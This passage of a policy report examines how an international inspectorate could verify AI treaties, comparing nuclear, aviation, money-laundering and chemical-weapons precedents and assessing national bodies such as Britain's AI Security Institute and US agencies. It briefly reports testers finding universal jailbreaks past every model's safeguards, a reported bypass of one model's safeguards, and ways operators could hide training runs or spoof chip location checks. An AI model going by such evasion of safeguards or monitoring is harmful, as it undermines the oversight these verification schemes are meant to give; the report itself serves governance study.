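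Both criticisms are fair, but the contracts have produced access quickly. METR's team began receiving it at Anthropic within 33 days of the pledge. The experiments will also give treaty negotiators experience they currently lack of what outsiders need to see inside an AI company.

### How the options compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and proposals above.

| | Independence | Speed | Protection of secrets | Law needed | If government and company both want to hide something |
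|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Strong towards the host, weak towards the inspectors' own state | Days, or continuous if inspectors live on site | Poor, since a rival's experts do the looking | Treaty and access laws in both states | The rival has good reason to search |
| Certification of states | Depends on each national regulator | Fast if the regulator acts, slow if it does not | Good | A licensing law in every state | The company may never face an outsider |
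| Escorted visits | Good, but escorts influence what inspectors see | Days | Fairly good | Treaty and national access laws | The government can delay or steer the visit |
| Own right of entry | Strong | Hours or days | Depends on the inspectorate's security | Treaty and the most far-reaching national laws | Inspectors can insist, but still need local enforcement |
| Evaluators under contract | Limited by funding and terms | Immediate once inside | Good, since the company sets the limits | Little beyond ordinary contract law | The company can narrow or end the access |

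No option does well on every criterion. Certification and contracts protect secrets best, but they would also make it easiest for a determined government and company to keep international inspectors away.

### The case for going through governments

The best argument for routed access is that governments with frontier developers might agree to it. Even modest direct access could give away secrets, as Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026). If inspectors received only daily totals of chip use, their home government might still be able to work out when a developer was starting a new model, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, by combining the totals with satellite images, power use and job advertisements.

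Daley describes a vicious circle. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators who insist on unrestricted access to AI companies could similarly end up with no inspections.

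National regulators may also find it easier than an international inspectorate to hire people who can follow what a company is doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. National regulators would also struggle to match company pay, but they could spread the cost and borrow experts from their intelligence services or universities. An inspectorate that relied on them would need fewer specialists of its own.

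Supporters of direct access can reply that when a national firewall protects secrets, everyone else has to trust the official behind it. The September dispute over Britain's access suggests that other governments, even close allies, would find it hard to give that trust. An agreement would have little value if states accepted it because it showed them almost nothing.

### The case for going direct

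Supporters of direct access can also point to timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, such as whether its monitoring covers every system its staff use. An evaluator who works in the building every day can notice problems with these procedures that an inspector who visits once a year may miss.

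This is a good argument for a permanent presence, but national officials could provide it. Amodei himself compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and a national authority usually employs those supervisors. Direct international access matters most when the government and the company want to hide the same thing.

A right of entry would not guarantee that inspectors got in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of data centres and AI developers among the methods that require the suspected state's approval. Other governments can use satellite images, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers without that approval. These methods are better for finding a hidden data centre than for learning what a known one is doing, but they could help inspectors decide where to ask for access.

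More access would not necessarily produce clear answers. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results are informative about how a model behaves outside the test. A government could therefore admit inspectors and still dispute what an alarming result meant. Direct access would at least let inspectors choose the test and see the raw evidence.

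A mixed system could keep most of the benefits of both routes. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China in which national law requires companies to produce tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly defined records or reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Visits would still go through governments, but neither government could quietly stop the secretariat from noticing a gap.

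An AI treaty could also provide for private interviews and a confidential line for employees. These measures would reveal far less about how a model works than access to its code would, so they might be easier to negotiate. It is uncertain whether the US or Chinese government would accept even that much.

### Why direct access still needs national law

If a treaty gave inspectors the right to enter any large data centre and a guard in Texas refused to let them in, they would still need a warrant from an American judge. Under the US chemical weapons law, only the government can apply for one. If a law for AI had the same rule, a government that sympathised with the company could delay applying. The law could instead let the inspectorate apply to the court itself, as the European Commission does for Euratom inspections.

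Inspectors also need immunity, because they would look at trade secrets and copy evidence, either of which could otherwise lead to a lawsuit or an espionage charge. The CWC obliges states to protect inspectors from this, but a treaty guarantee does little for an inspector on trial unless the local court recognises it. Companies need protection too, because an inspector with immunity could sell what she has learned. The head of the OPCW can waive an inspector's immunity, and an AI treaty could also provide compensation for companies whose secrets leak.

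The rules on exporting data could cause the most trouble. Most international inspectors in the United States would be foreign nationals, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could bar them from the model they came to test. The implementing law would have to exempt inspectors from such orders. In Europe, privacy law also limits sending personal data to international organisations, and a data centre's logs may contain customers' names.

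Congress could also limit what AI inspectors send abroad, as the United States already does with chemical samples. A limit that covered only model weights and source code would do little harm, because inspectors could examine these on site. If it also covered logs and test results, inspectors would have no evidence to show the other member states. The treaty should therefore list what inspectors can take out of the country, and each state's law should allow this before the first inspection.

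Evaluators who work under contract avoid most of these problems, but the employees who give them information do not. An employee who tells an outside assessor about a hidden training run may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company can promise not to punish her, but a statute that makes the promise enforceable would protect her better.

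## How can an inspectorate check the national authority itself?

An inspectorate can test a national authority's figures against its own measurements, audit the authority, inspect a suspected site at short notice, and gather information that never passes through the authority. These methods catch different failures. For example, an audit can expose an authority with too few engineers, but a capable authority that lies on its government's orders may pass.

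### How the IAEA tests a state's accounts

Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA checks them. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to make independent measurements and observations, and to take "due account" of how well the state's system works. These systems may differ widely in effectiveness, according to an IAEA article about them.

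Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 10 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 48. Its books should show 12 tonnes. Staff list every container in the building, and inspectors pick some at random to weigh and analyse. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the containers after they were measured. The inspectors also compare the 48 tonnes with what the customers say they received. If the containers hold only 11 tonnes and measurement error cannot account for the gap, the state must explain it.

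In 1992, the IAEA used measurements of this kind to expose a false declaration by North Korea. The country had said that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times.

Checking the accounts shows whether a declaration is correct, but the declaration may still leave things out. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly checking the material Iraq had declared. The agency's members responded with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. As of 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025).

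The IAEA also evaluates each state as a whole, roughly once a year. Its analysts check whether the state's declared mines, reactors, imports and research make sense together. When the IAEA plans its work in a state, it treats the effectiveness of the national system as an important factor. A strong system can save inspectors time, as Euratom's did.

Even with this information, the IAEA often cannot rule out hidden material. According to the agency, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 states it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The EU (2026) later told the agency's board that the number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 and that 63 evaluations were unfinished. An AI inspectorate should expect to be in the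 same position with many of its members for years.

Iran's case shows what independent checks can find and how they fail. IAEA inspectors detected nuclear material at places Iran had not declared, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then passed a law restricting its cooperation with the agency. A year later the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The agency could no longer do its work properly anywhere in Iran except at the Bushehr power plant. Other governments knew that the inspectors had lost access, but they did not know where the uranium was.

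### Applying state evaluation to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in these evaluations. She asked how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want to introduce it, and how soon they could.

The IAEA draws on what the state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and any other information, from news stories to tips from other governments. Krawec attributes much of the system's success to comparing the three. The comparison is useful for checking a national authority because only the state's own reports have to come through that authority.

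She discusses three tools in detail:

- A database of public information, which she rates as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting, which she gives a medium rating. Developers already publish descriptions of their models and could add summaries of computing use or the results of safety tests.
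- A complete hardware inventory for each data centre, which she rates low, because it would take a central body with the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, and are little help in judging how much cheating it would catch. Ranked by their usefulness for checking a national authority, the tools would fall in almost the reverse order. A government can keep a secret site out of the news, and a developer that is helping to hide it will not volunteer the details. An inventory, by contrast, gives inspectors serial numbers to compare with those in the racks.

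Krawec takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI". She recommends starting with the database, building overlapping sources, and setting up an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. This work could begin before any treaty existed, and a future inspectorate would then have several years of records that no national authority had edited.

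### Auditing the regulator: aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, audits the national offices that license airlines and pilots. It made these audits compulsory for its members in 1999.

In an audit by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the national aviation office first answers several hundred standard questions and supplies evidence. Auditors then come to interview officials, read licensing files and visit some of the companies the office oversees. ICAO turns the answers into a percentage score, and the state writes a plan to correct its failings. ICAO can return to check whether the state has corrected them. In the mid-2020s the average score worldwide was about 70 percent.

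If the auditors find an immediate danger, such as an office that certifies airlines without checking them properly, ICAO gives the state a short time to deal with it before publishing a warning. Thailand received one in June 2015. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines after the audit, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new routes there. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and began recertifying its airlines from scratch. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

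Thailand did much more than change its paperwork, because its tourist industry depended on those flights. Worldwide, however, states have generally scored better on having aviation laws than on employing enough qualified inspectors or making companies fix known problems. A parliament can pass a law based on ICAO's model text in one session, but correcting a shortage of engineers takes years and a larger budget.

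### Auditing the regulator: money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, distinguishes a country's laws from their results more clearly. FATF and nine regional bodies evaluate more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other governments read each country's laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks, and draft a report that the members debate and adopt.

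The country receives one set of grades for its compliance with 40 recommendations, which mostly concern laws and institutions. A second set, for 11 outcomes, covers whether the system works in practice, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers and seize their assets. A country with poor grades usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring while they complete agreed reforms.

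The FATF's grey list had 20 jurisdictions on it in October 2025. Three more countries, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, were on a separate blacklist, and the FATF asks its members to take tougher measures against them. Grey-listing carries no formal sanctions, but it makes banks more careful. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

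This pressure does produce laws. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still did poorly at making them work. South Africa rushed a large package of amendments through parliament in December 2022, but the FATF still grey-listed it two months later. Besides passing laws, South Africa had to show, among other things, that it was investigating and prosecuting more complex cases before it came off the list in October 2025.

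International standards require firms that set up companies to identify their customers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance without asking any government, by posing as customers and emailing thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in the United States did worse than those in many small tax havens, which had been under far more pressure from the FATF and similar bodies.

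An AI inspectorate could use all of these methods. Auditors could take 20 company returns from a national authority's files and trace each one to the data centre's invoices. They could join one of the authority's own inspections and, if the treaty allowed it, try to rent thousands of chips under a false name. The inspectorate should grade a country's results separately from its laws, because most governments will find it easier to pass laws than to get results. But these audits happen years apart, and they measure an authority's competence much better than its honesty.

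### Challenge inspections: the rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member that suspects another of a breach should first try to settle the matter by asking it questions where possible. The accused state has up to ten days to answer, but the accuser can skip this step and request a challenge inspection directly. To request one, the accuser must name the provision it thinks the accused state has broken, describe the site and supply the information behind its suspicion.

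The host's national authority still receives and escorts the inspectors, who cannot be nationals of the host or the accusing state. The accusing state may send an observer, whom the host should normally accept, and a refusal goes into the final report. The deadlines are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, and most run from when the inspectors land.

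| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The OPCW tells the host state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The team reaches the boundary of a declared site; at any other site, the host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the boundary of an undeclared site |
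| 108 hours after landing | The host gives the team access inside |

The long wait at the end allows time for the two sides to argue about the boundary. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team arrives at the site, the host's wider boundary applies. While they wait, inspectors can take air and soil samples from a strip 50 metres wide around the outside and check vehicles as they leave. They cannot search people or their private cars. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

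The host can therefore have five days' notice before inspectors enter the buildings. At an AI company, that would be more than enough time to erase the logs, and the rule on private cars would let an engineer drive away with a copy of the model.

### Why no state has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for the OPCW's help through missions arranged case by case, generally with the host's consent, in Britain, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere.

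Under these rules, a cautious government has several reasons not to request an inspection. Its evidence may expose a spy or reveal how good its satellites are. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used its five days to hide the evidence, that state can claim that they have cleared it. The OPCW's Executive Council must also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay part of the cost. Even an accuser with good evidence may expect a request to inspect one of its own military bases in return.

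Some critics think members have been too cautious. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research group, urged governments to set a precedent. Governments have kept to other methods. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain also asked Sudan, which faces allegations of its own, to complete a credible national investigation.

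Missing information from members would also slow down a team that had to leave at short notice. By 31 May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW which airports inspectors should use, 107 had provided nothing about the radio frequencies inspectors could use, and 20 had not given proper information about visas.

A funding shortfall could stop an inspectorate's checks altogether. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget and planned to pause operational activities in December. By October the United States, its largest funder, had paid only 20 percent of its contribution. If an AI inspectorate relied as heavily on the country with the most frontier developers, that country could weaken it by paying late.

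Short-notice inspections work better when nobody has to make an accusation. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason. The two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. A quota like this makes asking for an inspection routine, though it does not protect a treaty from a state that decides to stop cooperating, as Russia did when it suspended inspections in August 2022. An AI treaty could give each member a few requests a year that need no stated reason.

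### Information that bypasses the authority

Some of the most important discoveries about secret weapons programmes began with people outside the official system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors.

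Such sources often have their own aims. The Iranian group wanted to overthrow the government, and its claims were more credible once IAEA inspectors had checked them. Intelligence agencies are even harder to rely on, because they choose what to share and rarely explain how they know it. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of checking intelligence as one of its main drawbacks. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 turned out to be wrong, which is a good reason for inspectors to treat a tip as the start of an inquiry.

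Whistleblowers can reveal things that cameras would not. Baker and colleagues point out that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Hundreds of electricians, engineers and suppliers may work on a large data centre, but in a country that imprisons leakers, they might all stay silent.

Satellite images can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says infrared images may also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone cannot show whether a data centre is training AI or, say, running climate simulations. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

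False alarms could be a large problem even for a good test. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperated. Suppose an inspectorate used a test that was right 95 percent of the time on 1,000 data centres, ten of which were hiding a training run. It would flag nine or ten of those ten and about 50 of the others. Inspectors could follow up 60 leads, but they could not treat any of them as proof, and an operator hiding a training run might disguise it in ways the test had never been tried on.

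Trade records may be more useful for AI than satellites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can spread a training run over several small sites, but very few companies make advanced chips. If those companies and the exporting states reported sales to the inspectorate, it could compare the sales to each importing state with what that state declared. Smuggling and resale through other countries would make the comparison less reliable, and a state that made its own chips could avoid it.

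The chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, using a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip took less than four milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 400 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the approved location while the real chip worked elsewhere.

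Chips that securely recorded how much computing they had done would be better still, but nobody has built them for this purpose. Nvidia's H100 already counts its calculations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, so a determined state could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. He concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least developed.

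### An example: the second hall

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. The site has a second hall with 40,000 more, which the state declares as a warehouse, and the national authority knows about the extra chips. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, so the declared chips would draw 30 megawatts, but the site draws 90.

Trade records might give the first sign of a false declaration. Suppose chip makers report selling 100,000 chips to companies in the country, but the country's declarations for all sites add up to 60,000. The inspectorate asks about the other 40,000, and the authority replies that a dealer sold them abroad. If the operator had bought those chips through a shell company in a third country, the figures would have matched and the inspectorate would have had no reason to ask.

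Satellite images then show rows of cooling units on the warehouse roof and a new electrical substation. The authority apologises for a clerical error and says that the building contains ordinary servers, which the treaty does not cover. The inspectorate can't easily disprove this from satellite images. If the operator had divided the chips among ten small buildings, the images might not have attracted attention.

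Inspectors on a routine visit count 20,000 chips in the first hall, the number declared. They ask for the electricity records, which should show whether the site draws 30 megawatts or 90, but the second hall has its own meter and the escorts provide only the first hall's bill. When the inspectors ask to enter the second hall, the escorts offer photographs instead. The inspectors record the refusal, which they could not have done without knowing about the hall.

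An audit of the authority might find that its officials had not visited the second hall or checked the operator's purchases. If the authority had just been careless, the finding could solve the problem, because the state would send someone to count. But this authority is lying, so its files contain a report of a visit that never took place. The auditors would catch the lie only if they picked that file and questioned the official who supposedly made the visit.

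An electrician who wired the hall could expose the site with one photograph of the racks, if she knew whom to send it to and believed her name would stay secret. Chips that reported their location would also expose the site, unless the operator had disabled the feature or stolen the chips' keys. Chips bought before this feature existed would not report their location.

By now another state has enough evidence to request a challenge inspection under rules like the CWC's. If it puts good relations first, the inquiry may end there. If it goes ahead, the operator has up to five days before anyone enters. To hide the chips, the operator would have to disconnect and remove 5,000 servers, each holding eight chips. The authority must start recording the trucks that leave within a day of the notice, and the inspectors would then watch the gates, so they would probably find most of the chips still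 in place. But the logs would be long gone, so the inspectors could prove that the inspected state had under-reported the site but might never learn what it had trained there.

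## Which existing national AI bodies could take the role?

By December 2026 no government had an AI office that could do all three jobs of a national authority without new powers, new staff or both. Most of the institutes that know how to test frontier models have no power to compel companies, and that power usually belongs to offices that cannot test a model.

### What the office would need

Collecting data, hosting inspectors and enforcing the law make different demands. A suitable office would have:

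- the power to compel data on training runs, chips and safety tests
- a power of entry, for when the owner of a data centre refuses to open the door
- enough technical skill to question a developer's test results and explain a site to inspectors
- staff with security clearances, since a data centre may also run military work
- distance from the companies it oversees and from offices whose job is to promote them
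- a channel to foreign counterparts, to trace a training run split between countries
- penalties that a very rich company would notice

One lesson from nuclear power is that a regulator should be separate from any body that promotes the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, now requires its members to separate their regulators effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such rule, and in the United States, companies file their declarations under it with the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

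### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best claim to technical skill. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how AISI tests models with many of the public version's restrictions removed and tells developers what it finds so that they can fix weaknesses before release. In October 2026 it was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

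It has also tested models for long enough to show whether they are changing. It regularly looks for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that finding one took the institute's testers minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. An inspectorate would have trouble hiring people who can do this work.

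AISI has no legal powers, however. It cannot approve or ban a model, and companies give it access to unreleased ones voluntarily. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Britain still had no general AI statute in September 2026. A backbench bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get far without government support.

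Ministers have since used stronger language. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even the proposed duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims of an AI attack. When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out his plans around the start of December, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not propose to compel them.

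AISI is well connected internationally. It houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks and has the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham has opened AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

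AISI's distance from industry is harder to judge. Several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which is probably unavoidable because so few people have built a frontier model. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In July 2026 the government broke up the technology department and moved AI policy, along with its dealings with AISI, to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). A new taskforce at the centre of government will look for growth from AI. The move will make it easier for AISI to get the prime minister's attention, but it will also work close to officials who want AI companies to invest in Britain.

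Some of the missing powers may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would bring large data centres under security rules and have Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervise them. Ofcom would then have reason to know where the large data centres are and who runs them, but it would not know what their customers were training.

### The American testing centre

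The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US Commerce Department. It took its current name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, that companies gave it versions with weaker safeguards, and that the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. So the centre has skill, access and some provision for secret work. But Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*,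 reported that the original 2024 agreements were not legally binding.

White House officials soon told the centre to take down the May announcement and stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and his successor a few months later, the Associated Press reported. By October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

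CAISSI also depends on companies for some of its tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that CAISSI worked on with Scale AI, a data company. The test has 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and Scale has run it on about 30 frontier models. Meta, which develops such models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. The test may be good, but a foreign inspector would want to know who had seen the questions.

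### The NSA's part

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that this part does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

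The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because it both sets the standard and judges models against it. She proposes that research centres which work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision.

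The NSA has the technical skill and security clearances for the role, but it would be an awkward host for international inspectors because its main job is spying on other countries. Inspectors from those countries would worry that the agency might tamper with their laptops or copy data from them, and the agency would not want inspectors to learn its methods.

### The export-control bureau

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already does much of this intermediary work for chemicals. Its power in AI comes from export law, which lets it demand records and issue subpoenas. A company that deliberately breaks export rules risks fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the individuals responsible risk up to 20 years in prison.

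In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to AI models even within the company that made them. Its order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). CNN learned that Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards and would let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (Geo News, 2026). Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models.

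For those weeks the department was in effect licensing a model, although the executive order signed the same month had disclaimed any licensing scheme. But export law governs who receives a technology, so it is unclear whether BIS could use it to ask how large a training run was if only Americans worked on it and nothing was exported. BIS's right to seek warrants for international inspectors also covers only chemical inspections.

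The United States came close to having a declaration system for AI. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 calculations and on very large computing clusters. The reports would also cover how companies protected their models and what their safety tests had found. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. For its authority, BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industry. The proposal implemented an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. A future administration could revive much of the text.

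BIS scores badly on distance. The Commerce Department wants to sell American AI abroad, and Lutnick said the work on approving Fable would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The government has also been fighting Anthropic, one of the main developers, which sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Inspectors would have reason to doubt a national authority's account of a company if the authority were either too friendly or too hostile to it.

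### The federal task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

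The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the force will have. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorised it. The force has no testers of its own, and its purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a reasonable view in his job but one that would make escorting foreign inspectors awkward.

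Its report could still matter, because it is reportedly chartered to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal advice on this is voluntary so far. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten recommended practices for incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

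### State laws and the national voice

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are the closest thing the United States has to a compulsory AI declaration. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

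New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. An Illinois AI law, in force since January 2026, covers employers who use AI in hiring, so an inspectorate would learn nothing about training runs from returns filed under it.

A company could therefore report a serious incident to two states on different timetables, and not to the federal government. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so an inspectorate would write to the federal government. If it asked about the incident, federal officials might have to ask California, which has no general duty to hand over what a company told it in confidence.

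Congress could fix this by passing a law to implement the treaty. In a 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that a federal law carrying out a valid treaty overrides state law. An implementing act for AI could let states keep collecting reports but require them to send copies to a federal office, or it could replace the state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws. If Congress ended the states' reporting requirements before creating federal ones, the country would have less information to declare than it has now.

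The differing thresholds would also need attention. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold. An American return based on Californian data would therefore omit the model, while the EU AI Office would have been notified of it if the developer sold it in Europe.

### Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and India

South Korea comes closest to having everything the role requires. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations that meet some further conditions to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's premises. Large foreign companies must name a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can serve with orders. The country's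 AI safety institute, which opened in 2024 inside a state research institute, can supply the technical knowledge.

The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would barely affect a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry also has less motive to enforce the rules strictly, because its main task is to make Korea a leading AI power. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

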